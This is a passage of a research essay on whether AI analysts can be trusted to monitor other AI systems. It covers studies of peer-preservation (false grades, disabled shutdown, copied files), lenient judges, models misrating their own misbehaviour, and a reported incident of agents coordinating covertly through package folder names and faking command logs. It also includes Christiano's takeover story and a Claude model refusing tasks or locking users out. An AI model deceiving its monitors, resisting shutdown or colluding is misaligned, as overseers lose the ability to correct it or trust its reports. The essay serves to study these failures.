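- two probes, which look for signs of lying in a model's internal activity
- a classifier that uses the probabilities a model gives to its "yes" and "no" answers
- a second AI that reads the model's written reasoning

Each detector's score was the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing would score 0.5. When a prompt told the models to lie, the probes and the classifier had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. When the models had learned through training to hide something, those medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

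The AI that read the reasoning still scored 0.82, but partly because Cooney and colleagues used models whose reasoning revealed what they believed. Researchers cannot tell that a model is lying unless they know what it believes, so they can test a detector only on lies they can already detect in some other way. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may be useful alongside other evidence but cannot support a confident claim about what a model believes.

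*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results for probes trained on about 163,000 transcripts, including on seven models that Cooney and colleagues had built. Again, the comparison includes only lies where the written reasoning shows the hidden goal, and an analyst whose reasoning looked innocent would be harder to detect.

Other researchers are trying to train models to disclose more. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second persona with access to the model's internal states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes showing a model many levels of oversight during training, so that people can later ask it to answer as if a near-perfect evaluator were judging it. That would work only if the model generalized to an evaluator better than any it saw in training.

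The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved towards a method that doesn't rely on questions. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes that researchers track the structure a model acquires in training, use it to estimate quantities such as the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce that estimate. A critical review, *ARC's research agenda*, finds one concrete result so far, for simple, untrained networks with random weights. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the centre about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

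### Errors that agree with each other

Even an agency whose analysts all tried to be accurate could end up with a confident but false picture. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) makes this argument about AI safety research. It considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the work of showing that the next, more powerful AI is safe, and it assumes that the agents are not scheming. That work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new AI is not scheming either.

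Much of that work has no clear test of success, and people make systematic errors in judging it. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one. If people reward the agents for work that looks right, training will remove only the errors that people notice. The agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human would make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under examination know that it is being tested.

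Papers can share an error as well as have their own. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give some evidence that a new AI is safe. Together they look convincing, but if they all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters for surveillance. Suppose ten AI reports examine a site that is breaking the rules, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly clearing it. If their errors are independent, all ten will clear it about once in 10 million times. Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that the violation falls into a blind spot that all ten share. If s is the chance of a shared blind spot, m the chance that a single report misses the violation for other reasons, and n the number of reports, then

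probability that all reports clear the site = s + (1 − s) × mⁿ

With these figures, the result is just over 5 per cent. More reports from the same model would make the file look more thorough but would never bring the result below 5 per cent.

Human researchers also make errors and share assumptions, and science has usually corrected them in time. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this depends on being able to fail safely and try again, which may not be possible if the first serious error leads to the release of a dangerous AI. Errors in surveillance should be somewhat easier to correct because inspections would give the agency regular feedback, though mostly on cases its analysts report. The argument is also weak where a simple program can do the checking.

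Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect such errors but don't measure how common they would be. They cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. These rates don't carry over to ordinary monitoring work, which is rarely impossible.

### Christiano's story of a world without bad news

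In 2021 Christiano wrote a story about where these problems could lead if AI systems watched most of an economy. In the story, machines run factories, choose investments, write audits and design other machines. People soon cannot follow what the machines do, so they judge the machines by results, such as profits, safe cities in war games and products that sell.

Some early failures are easy to understand. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the messages leaving it, so everything seems fine from outside.

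People respond to each failure by adding more monitoring. They penalise fraud that comes to light later, correct the audits, and check the city by satellite. They also audit the auditors and put cameras in their offices. If someone disables one camera, a hundred others will record it. The machines learn to avoid anything that would look bad now or next year.

Criminals start using drones to steal, kidnap and extort. Cities build automated defences, and new rules make it possible to trace an attack to someone who can be held responsible. The system works, although people don't understand the rules or the surveillance behind them. States also sign treaties that nobody fully understands, and because no one is dying, people conclude that the treaties work.

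At first, AI watchdogs can explain why a particular change is dangerous, and people act on their warnings. Eventually nobody can tell the real warnings from the false ones. Ordinary AI auditors find no problem, while auditors trained to be more sceptical always find one but can never demonstrate it in terms people understand. People have to ask another AI to learn whether a factory makes household goods or weapons. By this stage, the only real goal of the systems that hold everybody to account is to ensure that no problem gets reported.

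The detection system finally fails, and no report shows it. Machines put security flaws into the sensors, disrupt communications and seize the data centres, where they replace the incoming data with endless good news. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene, and every indicator looks perfect even though humans are dead or powerless.

Christiano did not present this story as his main forecast. He wrote that alignment was harder in the story than he expected, that society handled AI more competently, and that the outcome was worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each scale. These percentiles rank separate assumptions, so they don't give a probability for the whole story. He also thought it somewhat unlikely that all the machines would end up wanting exactly what their training had rewarded, which was for things to look good to people.

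In one of Christiano's variants, the AIs are scheming. They have an unrelated goal and behave well in training to gain power they can use later. These AIs don't care what the sensors show, so they don't need to corrupt them at the end. They only have to stop people from taking back control. Christiano thought this version would usually fail somewhat earlier. It might allow more technical solutions, but extra or stronger sensors would help much less.

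A reader asked why no AI inspector in the story earns a reward by exposing the others. Christiano replied that if an inspector could explain the danger in a way people understood, people would train inspectors to do that, and the plot would fail. His story therefore requires a plan that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every trick in it. He considered this one of the story's more pessimistic assumptions, especially if the change took several years and society was reasonably competent.

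He still takes a milder version of the worry seriously. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he guesses there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. One way he says this could happen is that people become unable to tell whether their AI assistants have found a real threat or are raising a false alarm.

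## Do current AI models misreport on other AI systems?

Current AI models do misreport on other AI systems in some tests. In 2026, several research groups had AI models assess other AI systems, and the models often gave better marks than the work deserved when they knew the consequences of a bad mark, even though nobody had told them to. In other experiments, by contrast, models reported wrongdoing readily or reported far too much of it. None of these experiments took place inside a surveillance system, but they are the closest thing to direct evidence on how an AI analyst would report on a system it watches.

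### Marking a partner that is about to fail

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether a model would protect another model from shutdown. Potter and colleagues call this behaviour peer-preservation. They tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5), two from Google (Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). (The press reports of April 2026 list seven, without Claude Opus 4.5.)

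The tests take place at a fictional AI company, where one model, the critic, assesses another, the peer. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a later replication on the forum LessWrong, describes six scenarios, two of which test for false evaluations:

- The critic summarises a year of financial data for the peer and gives a grade from A to C. The data show steady losses, so the company's guidelines require a C, and a C triggers the peer's shutdown.
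- The critic marks 20 of the peer's answers, and the company will retire the peer if its score falls below a threshold. The answers are bad enough that honest marking would fail it. One version uses questions about facts and another uses word associations. In a third, the critic looks for "harmful" outputs, with anything connected to the colour red as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

The third version is the most like surveillance work, since the critic has to look for forbidden content and say how much it found.

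Another scenario tests whether the critic grades honestly only when told it is being watched. In some runs, its instructions state that people are monitoring it and will retrain or replace it if it disobeys. In others, they state that nobody is watching.

The instructions never ask the critic to protect the peer. The critic learns about their shared past from a company file, from the file and its instructions together, or from a summary in its own memory. This history includes a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. Because models also make ordinary marking errors, the reported rates of false evaluation are differences from a baseline.

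All eight models protected their peers in some way, even peers they recognised as uncooperative, though they did so more often when the peer had been cooperative. Some also disabled shutdown mechanisms or copied the peer's files to another server. The highest rates in the study, close to 100 per cent, were for this kind of sabotage, not for false marks.

The models used different methods. tportal's *AI agenti nisu neutralni*, a Croatian press account, names GLM 4.7 as the model that favoured deception. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about the trade-off between accurate scores and protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and reasoned that this would lift the peer above the threshold. Both wrote this on a scratch pad they had been told nobody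 would monitor. A human reviewer who saw only the marks and the technical reasons might well accept them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task. It called the shutdown "unethical" and "harmful", argued that the peer deserved an appeal, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of the shutdown. An open refusal is much less dangerous to an official than a false mark, because the official knows the case is unresolved and can give it to someone else. But an analyst that refused every case likely to end in a shutdown would be of little use for enforcement.

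### Did the results hold up?

The direction of Potter and colleagues' results mostly held up when *Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated their core tests on five of the eight models. Critics again tilted their evaluations in favour of peers, more so for cooperative ones. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash were more than 20 points off. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash in their unchanged setup, their results also differed from those they had published. Google may have altered the model behind its service in the meantime, but outsiders can't check this.

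More reasoning made Gemini more protective of its peers but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less protective. The replication's sample was large enough to confirm the direction of the effect but not its size, so exact percentages for how often a given model protects its peers deserve little trust.

Both studies also used an AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to score the transcripts for false evaluations. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the model mainly had to find the mark the critic had given, which is much easier than deciding whether the mark was fair. The replicators also checked 50 transcripts by hand.

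*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports more varied behaviour. Yang gave GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 decisions about shutting down either themselves or a peer. Some models overrode the shutdown, some refused on moral grounds, and some complied fully. The models also protected themselves much more when the scenario included a peer. The rate of self-protection rose from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. An AI analyst would always have other AI systems around it, so testing it alone could make it look safer than it is.

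### Judges who know what their verdict will do

A model may judge another leniently even if the two have no shared history. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judge models label the same 1,520 responses, which ranged from clearly safe to overtly harmful, as safe or unsafe. They varied only one sentence in the instructions, telling the judge that low scores would lead to the judged model's retraining, that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. A neutral version mentioned no consequences.

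The effects were largest for borderline responses, such as one that gives a factual description of which household chemicals react dangerously but includes no safety warnings. The table gives the share of borderline responses that each judge labelled unsafe in one of the three sets of test questions.

| Judge | No consequences mentioned | Retraining | Permanent shutdown | Release to millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
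| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 31.4% |

Every figure on the right is lower than the judge's neutral figure. DeepSeek-R1 would have flagged about 33 out of 100 borderline violations when no consequences were stated, and about 23 when high scores led to release.

The pattern doesn't look much like an attempt to rescue the judged model. A judge with that aim should have softened most under the threat of permanent shutdown, but none of the three did, and DeepSeek-R1 softened least there. Gupta and colleagues suspect the cause is a trained habit of avoiding conflict. They had expected the prospect of release to millions of users to make the judges stricter, but it made them more lenient.

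The judges also raised fewer false alarms. Qwen wrongly labelled 10 per cent of the clearly safe responses as unsafe under the neutral instructions, and 7.3 per cent under each of the others. The extra sentence seems to have raised the judges' threshold for an alarm in general. An agency with too many false alarms might want a higher threshold, but it would want to set it itself.

In support of the general pattern, Gupta and colleagues report that judges became more lenient or did not change in 58 of 72 combinations of judge, question set, type of response and stated consequence. This count slightly overstates the consistency, because it includes cases where the judge could not have become more lenient. Qwen, for example, never labelled a polite refusal unsafe in the first place.

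DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers searched the reasoning in 4,560 judgements for signs that it had considered the consequences. They found no words about retraining, shutdown, release or stakes. An official who read the model's reasoning to find out why a record had passed would see an ordinary discussion of the record.

An agency could hide the consequences from a model that only labels records as routine or suspicious, but it would be much harder to hide them from an analyst that writes the report officials base an inspection on.

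### Why would a model protect another?

Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the work on peer-preservation, told Kahn that her team does not know why models act to preserve each other. The paper lists four possible explanations: role-play, patterns copied from training data, a concept of harm that safety training made too broad, and perhaps a real motive to preserve other models.

The replication gives good evidence against loyalty among AIs as an explanation. The replicators kept the shared history the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee, who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the critics protected the human about as much as the AI. An automated check of the critics' reports confirmed that they had nearly always understood whether they were assessing a human or an AI.

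A general reluctance to cause harm fits this result better, and also fits Claude Haiku 4.5's talk of ethics and appeals. Fortune (2026) relates it to human behaviour, since models learn from text in which people try to save their loved ones and even strangers. But this reluctance could be worse for an agency than loyalty to other AIs, because the analyst might also avoid reporting the people who run a forbidden project. An analyst loyal only to AIs might still report them.

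Role-play is harder to rule out. Stories often feature a trusted colleague who is doomed, and a model trained on human writing may respond to a doomed colleague with a trust score of 9.5 by continuing the story in the familiar way. In 99 per cent of the replication transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it acknowledged the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and gave a justification. This shows that it hadn't simply misread the task, but it doesn't rule out role-play, because a model playing a rescuer would write the same thing.

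The behaviour may also be an artefact of the prompts. In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that earlier cases of models scheming to avoid their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. Without such language, the scheming almost disappeared. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. This answers one version of the objection, but the prompts contain another strong cue, a file on how much one piece of software trusts another. Companies don't usually keep such files, so a model that finds one may take it as a hint about what matters in the task.

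Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, who had no part in the research, told AI News (*AI Models Lie, Cheat, and Steal to Protect Other Models*, 2026) that the idea of model solidarity is "a bit too anthropomorphic". He thinks the models are doing weird things that people should try to understand better. The test with human employees supports his view on solidarity. But his point doesn't make the marks any more accurate, and Song has warned that AI models that grade other AI systems may already be giving them false scores.

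The cause matters most for choosing a remedy. If the trust file triggers the misreporting, the agency can keep the analyst from seeing any history. If the models misreport because they are reluctant to cause harm, the agency can ask the analyst only what happened and let someone else decide on penalties. Neither change would do much about an analyst that wanted to protect other AIs and could work out the consequences of its reports.

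### Will a model report its own misbehaviour?

An agency would have less need to catch its analysts if they confessed. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this with four models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6. They gave each model 150 tasks that tempted it to misbehave in one of three ways:

- following a suggested answer to a maths or science problem (sycophancy)
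- using an answer that appeared to have leaked (reward hacking)
- tailoring advice to a personal attribute such as the user's age (bias)

While it worked, the model could open a channel to an AI or human monitor and file a report on itself, with a quotation as evidence and a severity rating of low, medium or high. A separate model, GPT-5, read each session afterwards and judged whether it contained anything to report.

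When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16 per cent of the cases they should have. When the instructions required them to use a monitoring tool at least once, they filed about 87 reports for every 100 real cases. When the instructions tied the models' own evaluation to using a tool, they gained from filing reports and filed about 147 for every 100 real cases, so at least 47 of those were unnecessary. An analyst that loses points for false alarms has the opposite incentive, to stay silent.

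The results on severity are worse. Golchin and Wetter write in their summary that the models never reported high-severity misbehaviour, but their appendix shows that the models did report 478 cases that GPT-5 rated as medium or high, and rated 474 of them as low. The models were rarely this inaccurate about the type of misbehaviour, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 identified sycophancy correctly every time. In a surveillance system, a low rating would put a serious violation at the bottom of the queue.

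Golchin and Wetter also tested whether the recipient mattered. Given a choice between an AI monitor and a human one, most of the models strongly favoured the AI. The researchers then offered an AI monitor and three human ones, called junior, senior and lead, with otherwise identical descriptions. The models divided most of their reports between the AI and the junior, sent far fewer to the senior, and sent almost none to the lead. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models look for the most lenient monitor. The models' own explanation was that an AI would be more efficient and less of a burden on people, but the researchers dismiss this because neither was in the tool descriptions.

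The models may have had a more innocent reason to avoid the lead monitor. Most offices expect people to take small matters to a junior colleague, and the models had rated nearly all of their violations as small. A model can also know that a senior person's time is valuable without a tool description saying so. The ratings themselves are harder to excuse. The case for leniency-seeking would be much stronger if the models had rated their violations accurately and still avoided the lead monitor.

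The models also may not have classed some of the unreported 84 per cent as misbehaviour. GPT-5 counted a case as low severity if the misbehaviour appeared in the reasoning but never affected the answer. It also counted financial advice as biased if the model adapted it to a 68-year-old user's age, though many human advisers would consider adapting it part of their job.

The models differed in how often they switched monitoring off. In a variant where the first two attempts to use a tool failed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro then switched monitoring off in 47 per cent of its runs with two monitors, while Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in at most 3 per cent. An agency could use a test like this to choose between models, even if it learned little about why they differed.

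### Models that do report, and models that report too much

Training can teach a model to report on itself. Golchin and Wetter describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained AI agents to call a special tool whenever they were scheming. This reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did. However, developers can only train on misbehaviour that they can provoke or recognise.

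Models can also report well on other models when nothing in the task discourages it. In Hall and Thompson's tests, the best AI auditors caught nearly all the cheating in transcripts of other AI agents' work. Those auditors read finished transcripts, had no shared history with the agent, and were not told what would happen to it. Potter and colleagues added both a shared history and information about the consequences, while Gupta and colleagues added only the consequences. The contrast suggests that an analyst's ability to find violations does little to predict whether it will report them once it knows what is at stake. However, the studies used different models and tasks, so nobody has yet shown this within a single experiment.

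The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes the opposite failing. Anthropic gave the model access to a computer's command line, told it to take initiative, and showed it evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. The model often took drastic action, such as locking the users out of their systems or emailing journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

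That model was reporting people rather than AI systems, and it had instructions to be bold. Even so, the case makes it hard to claim that language models are lenient by nature. How much they report seems to depend heavily on a few words in their instructions. This is both useful and alarming for an agency, because whoever writes the analyst's instructions could change how many violations the agency learns about without changing the evidence or the law.

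### From a short test to years of service

In every scenario in the peer-preservation tests, an honest grade led to a shutdown. Most records in a real surveillance system would be innocent, and an honest report on them would harm nobody. The rate of inflated grades in the laboratory therefore does not predict an analyst's overall error rate. A model that inflated half its grades there might report accurately on nearly every record in service and still fail on the few cases that the agency exists to find.

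The test runs were also short and separate, and the critic only read a summary of its past with the peer. An analyst that watched the same data centre for three years would build up a real history with the systems there, unless the agency regularly erased its memory or moved it to another site. Since the tests found that models protected cooperative peers more, either precaution seems sensible. But nobody has measured how much a long history matters or whether models can sustain favouritism across thousands of reports.

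The replication tested five sizes of Qwen3.5 and found that the larger ones tended to protect their peers less, though the decline was not steady. The replicators suggest that safety training may work better on larger models. They also suggest that larger models may be better at noticing a test, in which case they might behave worse once deployed.

Further training may change the form of the problem more than its size. In OLMo-3-7B, a small model, the four kinds of protective misbehaviour added up to 16.3 per cent after one stage of training and 15.1 per cent at the end. Over the same period, copying the peer's files fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. An agency that had checked only for copied files would have concluded that the training worked. This is only one model, and larger ones may develop differently.

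The changed results for Gemini 3 Flash raise a more practical problem. If an AI analyst runs on a company's servers, the company can update the model without telling the agency, and earlier test results may no longer apply. To keep its test results valid, an agency would need its own fixed copy of the model and would have to retest it after every change to its instructions, memory or surrounding software.

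## When would AI analysts cooperate with the systems they watch?

The models in the peer-preservation tests inflated other models' marks without any agreement between them. But collusion often involves an exchange of favours. Economists have studied such exchanges between human supervisors and the people they supervise since the 1980s, and can say fairly precisely when honesty is more rewarding than collusion.

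### The price of a supervisor's silence

Jean Tirole published the standard model in 1986. It has a principal, a supervisor and an agent, who does the supervised work. In a workshop these might be the owner, the foreman and a worker. The worker knows how hard the job is and how much effort he puts in, while the owner sees only the output. The foreman sometimes finds evidence of how hard the job is, and the worker knows whether the foreman has found it.

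Suppose the owner pays for ten hours because a hard job would take that long, but this job is easy and takes six. If the foreman has proof that the job was easy and hides it, the worker is paid for four hours he didn't work, so he would give the foreman anything up to that amount to keep quiet. The foreman in the model can hide evidence but cannot forge it, so the only lie he can tell is that he found nothing.

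The owner can respond by paying the foreman more for evidence than for an empty report. Let R be the difference between the two payments, G the agent's gain from concealment, and k the share of a side payment that reaches the supervisor. The supervisor does better by reporting if

R > k × G

If the agent bribes the supervisor in cash, k might be close to 1. It is lower if the two have to disguise the payment, or if the agent instead does favours that burden him more than they benefit the supervisor. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) attributes the version of the model with such losses to later work by Tirole (1992).

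Suppose that hiding a forbidden training run is worth 100 to the watched system, and that half of any side payment is lost in transfer. The analyst can then get at most 50 for its silence, so a reward above 50 for reporting makes reporting the better choice. If the agency made secret payments so difficult that 90 per cent was lost, a reward just above 10 would be enough.

A supervisor whose pay depends on finding evidence may be unlucky and find none, so one who dislikes risk will want higher pay to make up for it. The best contract in the 1986 model is therefore a compromise between preventing collusion and insuring the supervisor against bad luck. The assumption that nobody can forge evidence is doubtful for an AI analyst, which writes judgements as well as passing on logs. If it earned a large reward for every violation it reported, it would have a reason to invent some.

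An analyst can also take a bribe before it has found anything. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes money to stop monitoring, and so never has any evidence to hide. They show that the principal can ignore this kind of deal if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. Those conditions probably hold for an AI analyst reading power logs that already exist, but they don't hold for one that has to retrain a foreign model and run hundreds of experiments on it. If that analyst were bribed to skip half the experiments, it would have no incriminating result in its files.

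### When the analyst wants the hidden outcome

Tirole's foreman cares about his pay and doesn't mind whether the worker has an easy afternoon. An AI analyst might care about what it is hiding. Let V be the value it places on the outcome that a report would prevent, perhaps because it wants the forbidden model to exist. The condition for honesty becomes

R > k × G + V

If V is 200 and the other figures stay the same, the reward must exceed 250. If V is larger than anything the principal can offer, no reward will work. Blocking bribes doesn't solve this, because the reward must exceed 200 even if k is zero. The watched system doesn't have to offer anything, so investigators who look for a payment or a secret message may find neither.

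It is also unclear what would count as a reward for an AI model. During training, developers reward a model with scores that change its later behaviour. Once deployed, it may receive no scores, and its honesty then depends on what it learned from the earlier ones. If a deployed analyst wants something other than to be honest, the agency would have to know what that is and be able to offer it in exchange for honesty.

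Human auditors are closer to Tirole's foreman, since most of them want fees and have no particular attachment to their clients' pollution.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a regulator changes auditors' incentives. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, which suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

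The two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old arrangement, and the others got a new one:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
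- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old arrangement without warning their auditors. At those plants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but the researchers found only 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent above the limit.

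The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the result.

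The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Weaker evidence suggests that two of them helped individually. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when accuracy began to affect pay. At plants under the old arrangement, auditors became more accurate after a back-check, apparently because they realised it could happen again. Duflo and colleagues think the reforms support one another. Back-checks alone would be weak if factories could still hire auditors known for leniency, and a higher fee alone would not stop an auditor from also taking a bribe.

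### Which reforms would work on an AI analyst?

Random assignment stops a factory from choosing a lenient auditor, but that helps only if some auditors are more lenient than others. If an agency runs 10,000 copies of one model, a data centre gets the same analyst whichever copy it is assigned. Rotating the copies between sites would still keep them from building a long history with one site.

Central payment would not directly affect an AI analyst that receives no fee, but it matters a great deal who chooses the analyst. If data centre operators could choose from a list of approved models, they would tend to pick the ones that raised the fewest alarms. Lenient models would then do most of the monitoring, even if no model was trying to protect anyone. An agency can prevent this by choosing and paying for the analysts itself.

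Back-checks look the most useful, because the agency can retrain or replace an analyst whose reports turn out to be wrong without knowing why they were wrong. The checks need independent evidence. The engineering colleges in Gujarat took their own samples from chimneys and waste pipes, whereas a second copy of the analyst that rereads the same log gathers no new evidence. The analyst also must not be able to predict which records the agency will check. The firms in Gujarat were more honest at the plants where they expected checks, and an AI analyst could do the same with its records.

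The nearest equivalent of paying for accuracy is to train the analyst on the results of back-checks. This should improve an analyst that only pursues a high score. But one that strongly wants the hidden outcome might accept a lower score on the few cases that matter to it, or behave well until training ends.

### Can many AI systems keep a secret?

An agency might hope that a conspiracy would fall apart if it needed enough AI systems to take part. Eric Drexler gives the fullest argument for this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and he adapted it for a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He assumes that each system might deceive people and asks how to arrange many of them so that they cannot do it together. His conditions apply fairly well to human conspiracies too:

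| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Few systems need to take part | Many do |
| Defectors | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it |
| Similarity | The systems share histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| Communication | Any two can talk freely | Information moves through a few limited channels |
| Repetition | They meet repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decides once and sees little |
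| Shared knowledge | All know that these conditions hold | They know little about the wider situation |

Drexler argues that developers would want most of what is in the right-hand column anyway. Several competing systems give better proposals than one, critics find more faults if their training rewards them for it, and a fixed model that starts fresh on each case gives more consistent results. He concludes that people could get trustworthy answers from systems they don't trust individually.

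Using more analysts can make it much less likely that all of them will join a conspiracy. If each of 20 analysts has a 90 per cent chance of joining, and they decide independently, the chance that all 20 join is about 12 per cent. With 50 analysts, it is about 0.5 per cent.

But having many analysts helps only if several of them see the same record. If an agency had 10 million records a day and assigned one analyst to each, any analyst could hide a violation alone. Having five analysts read every record would take 50 million readings a day. Even then, a lone dissenter would help only if its report reached a human official who could tell that it was right. Drexler's argument also concerns systems that answer questions, with tight control over what each one sees. An analyst that watches the same site for years and remembers what it has seen fits his design less well.

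Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they reject the approach described in the title. They imagine a city of sociopaths that a few children supposedly govern. The sociopaths start out in warring factions. The children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot, but this works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

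In Tirole's terms, a reward matters only while the principal controls it. Suppose ten analysts think they have a one in ten chance of seizing something worth a million, which they would share equally. Each expects 10,000 from the plot, so a reward of 50 for informing would tempt none of them. The agency could offer more, but it cannot outbid the plot if the analysts expect to gain control of everything the agency owns.

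Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a monitor must be clever enough to see through every trick but not clever enough to be dangerous itself. Hall and Thompson's tests suggest that such monitors exist for some current tasks. It is an open question whether this will remain true as the watched systems improve. Another argument is that if people use misaligned AIs to help build an aligned superintelligence, the AIs will lose their last chance at power when the work succeeds, so they will look hardest for ways to collude just before then.

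Drexler's argument depends on people being able to create and maintain his conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how capable the systems would have to be to defeat those conditions, beyond "smart enough to matter", and they assume in their analogy that the sociopaths can eventually seize the chest. For analysts not much more capable than today's, Drexler's list seems more useful, because an agency can test most of its conditions one by one. It is less reassuring about systems far better than people at finding weaknesses in an arrangement.

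### Cooperation between AIs with different goals

AI systems with conflicting aims might still collude, though Drexler counts such conflict as an obstacle. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she expects every country's military to come to depend on AI for defense against other countries' AI. If the AI systems of the United States and China were both severely misaligned, she argues, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even with different goals. She adds that all these systems would probably go through broadly similar training, which could give them similar reasons to undermine human control.

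Two AIs with different goals could still both gain from a deal. Suppose that each controls 5 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 90 per cent. If the AIs could take over and split everything equally, each would have 50 per cent, and neither would need to approve of the other's plans for its share. Some bargain could suit both unless one AI's gain was exactly the other's loss, as in chess.

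A bargain that suits both AIs can still fail. The stronger AI might take everything after a takeover, and a weaker AI that expected this might do better by siding with people. The AIs would also have to find each other, agree on terms and act together without anyone noticing. Cotra's scenario leaves much of this open, and she claims only that such cooperation may happen.

### The attack on Hugging Face

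In July 2026, many AI agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart found one another and worked together for days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, reconstructs what happened. OpenAI published its own report the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the incident as agents escaping the company's control.

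OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had got in. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into that way, though the test's designers had not intended this.

The agents worked in separate sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), but they all downloaded software packages from the same internal store. Some agents with impossible tasks were looking for a way to cheat when they noticed traces of the others' downloads. On 8 July, one of them started a message board by creating folders in the store and using the folder names as messages. More than 50 agents joined within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

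The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag illegitimately, so they spent much of their effort trying to deceive it. One agent became a coordinator and issued roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Others learned to make the record show one command while they ran another. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain such fakes, all apparently small tests.

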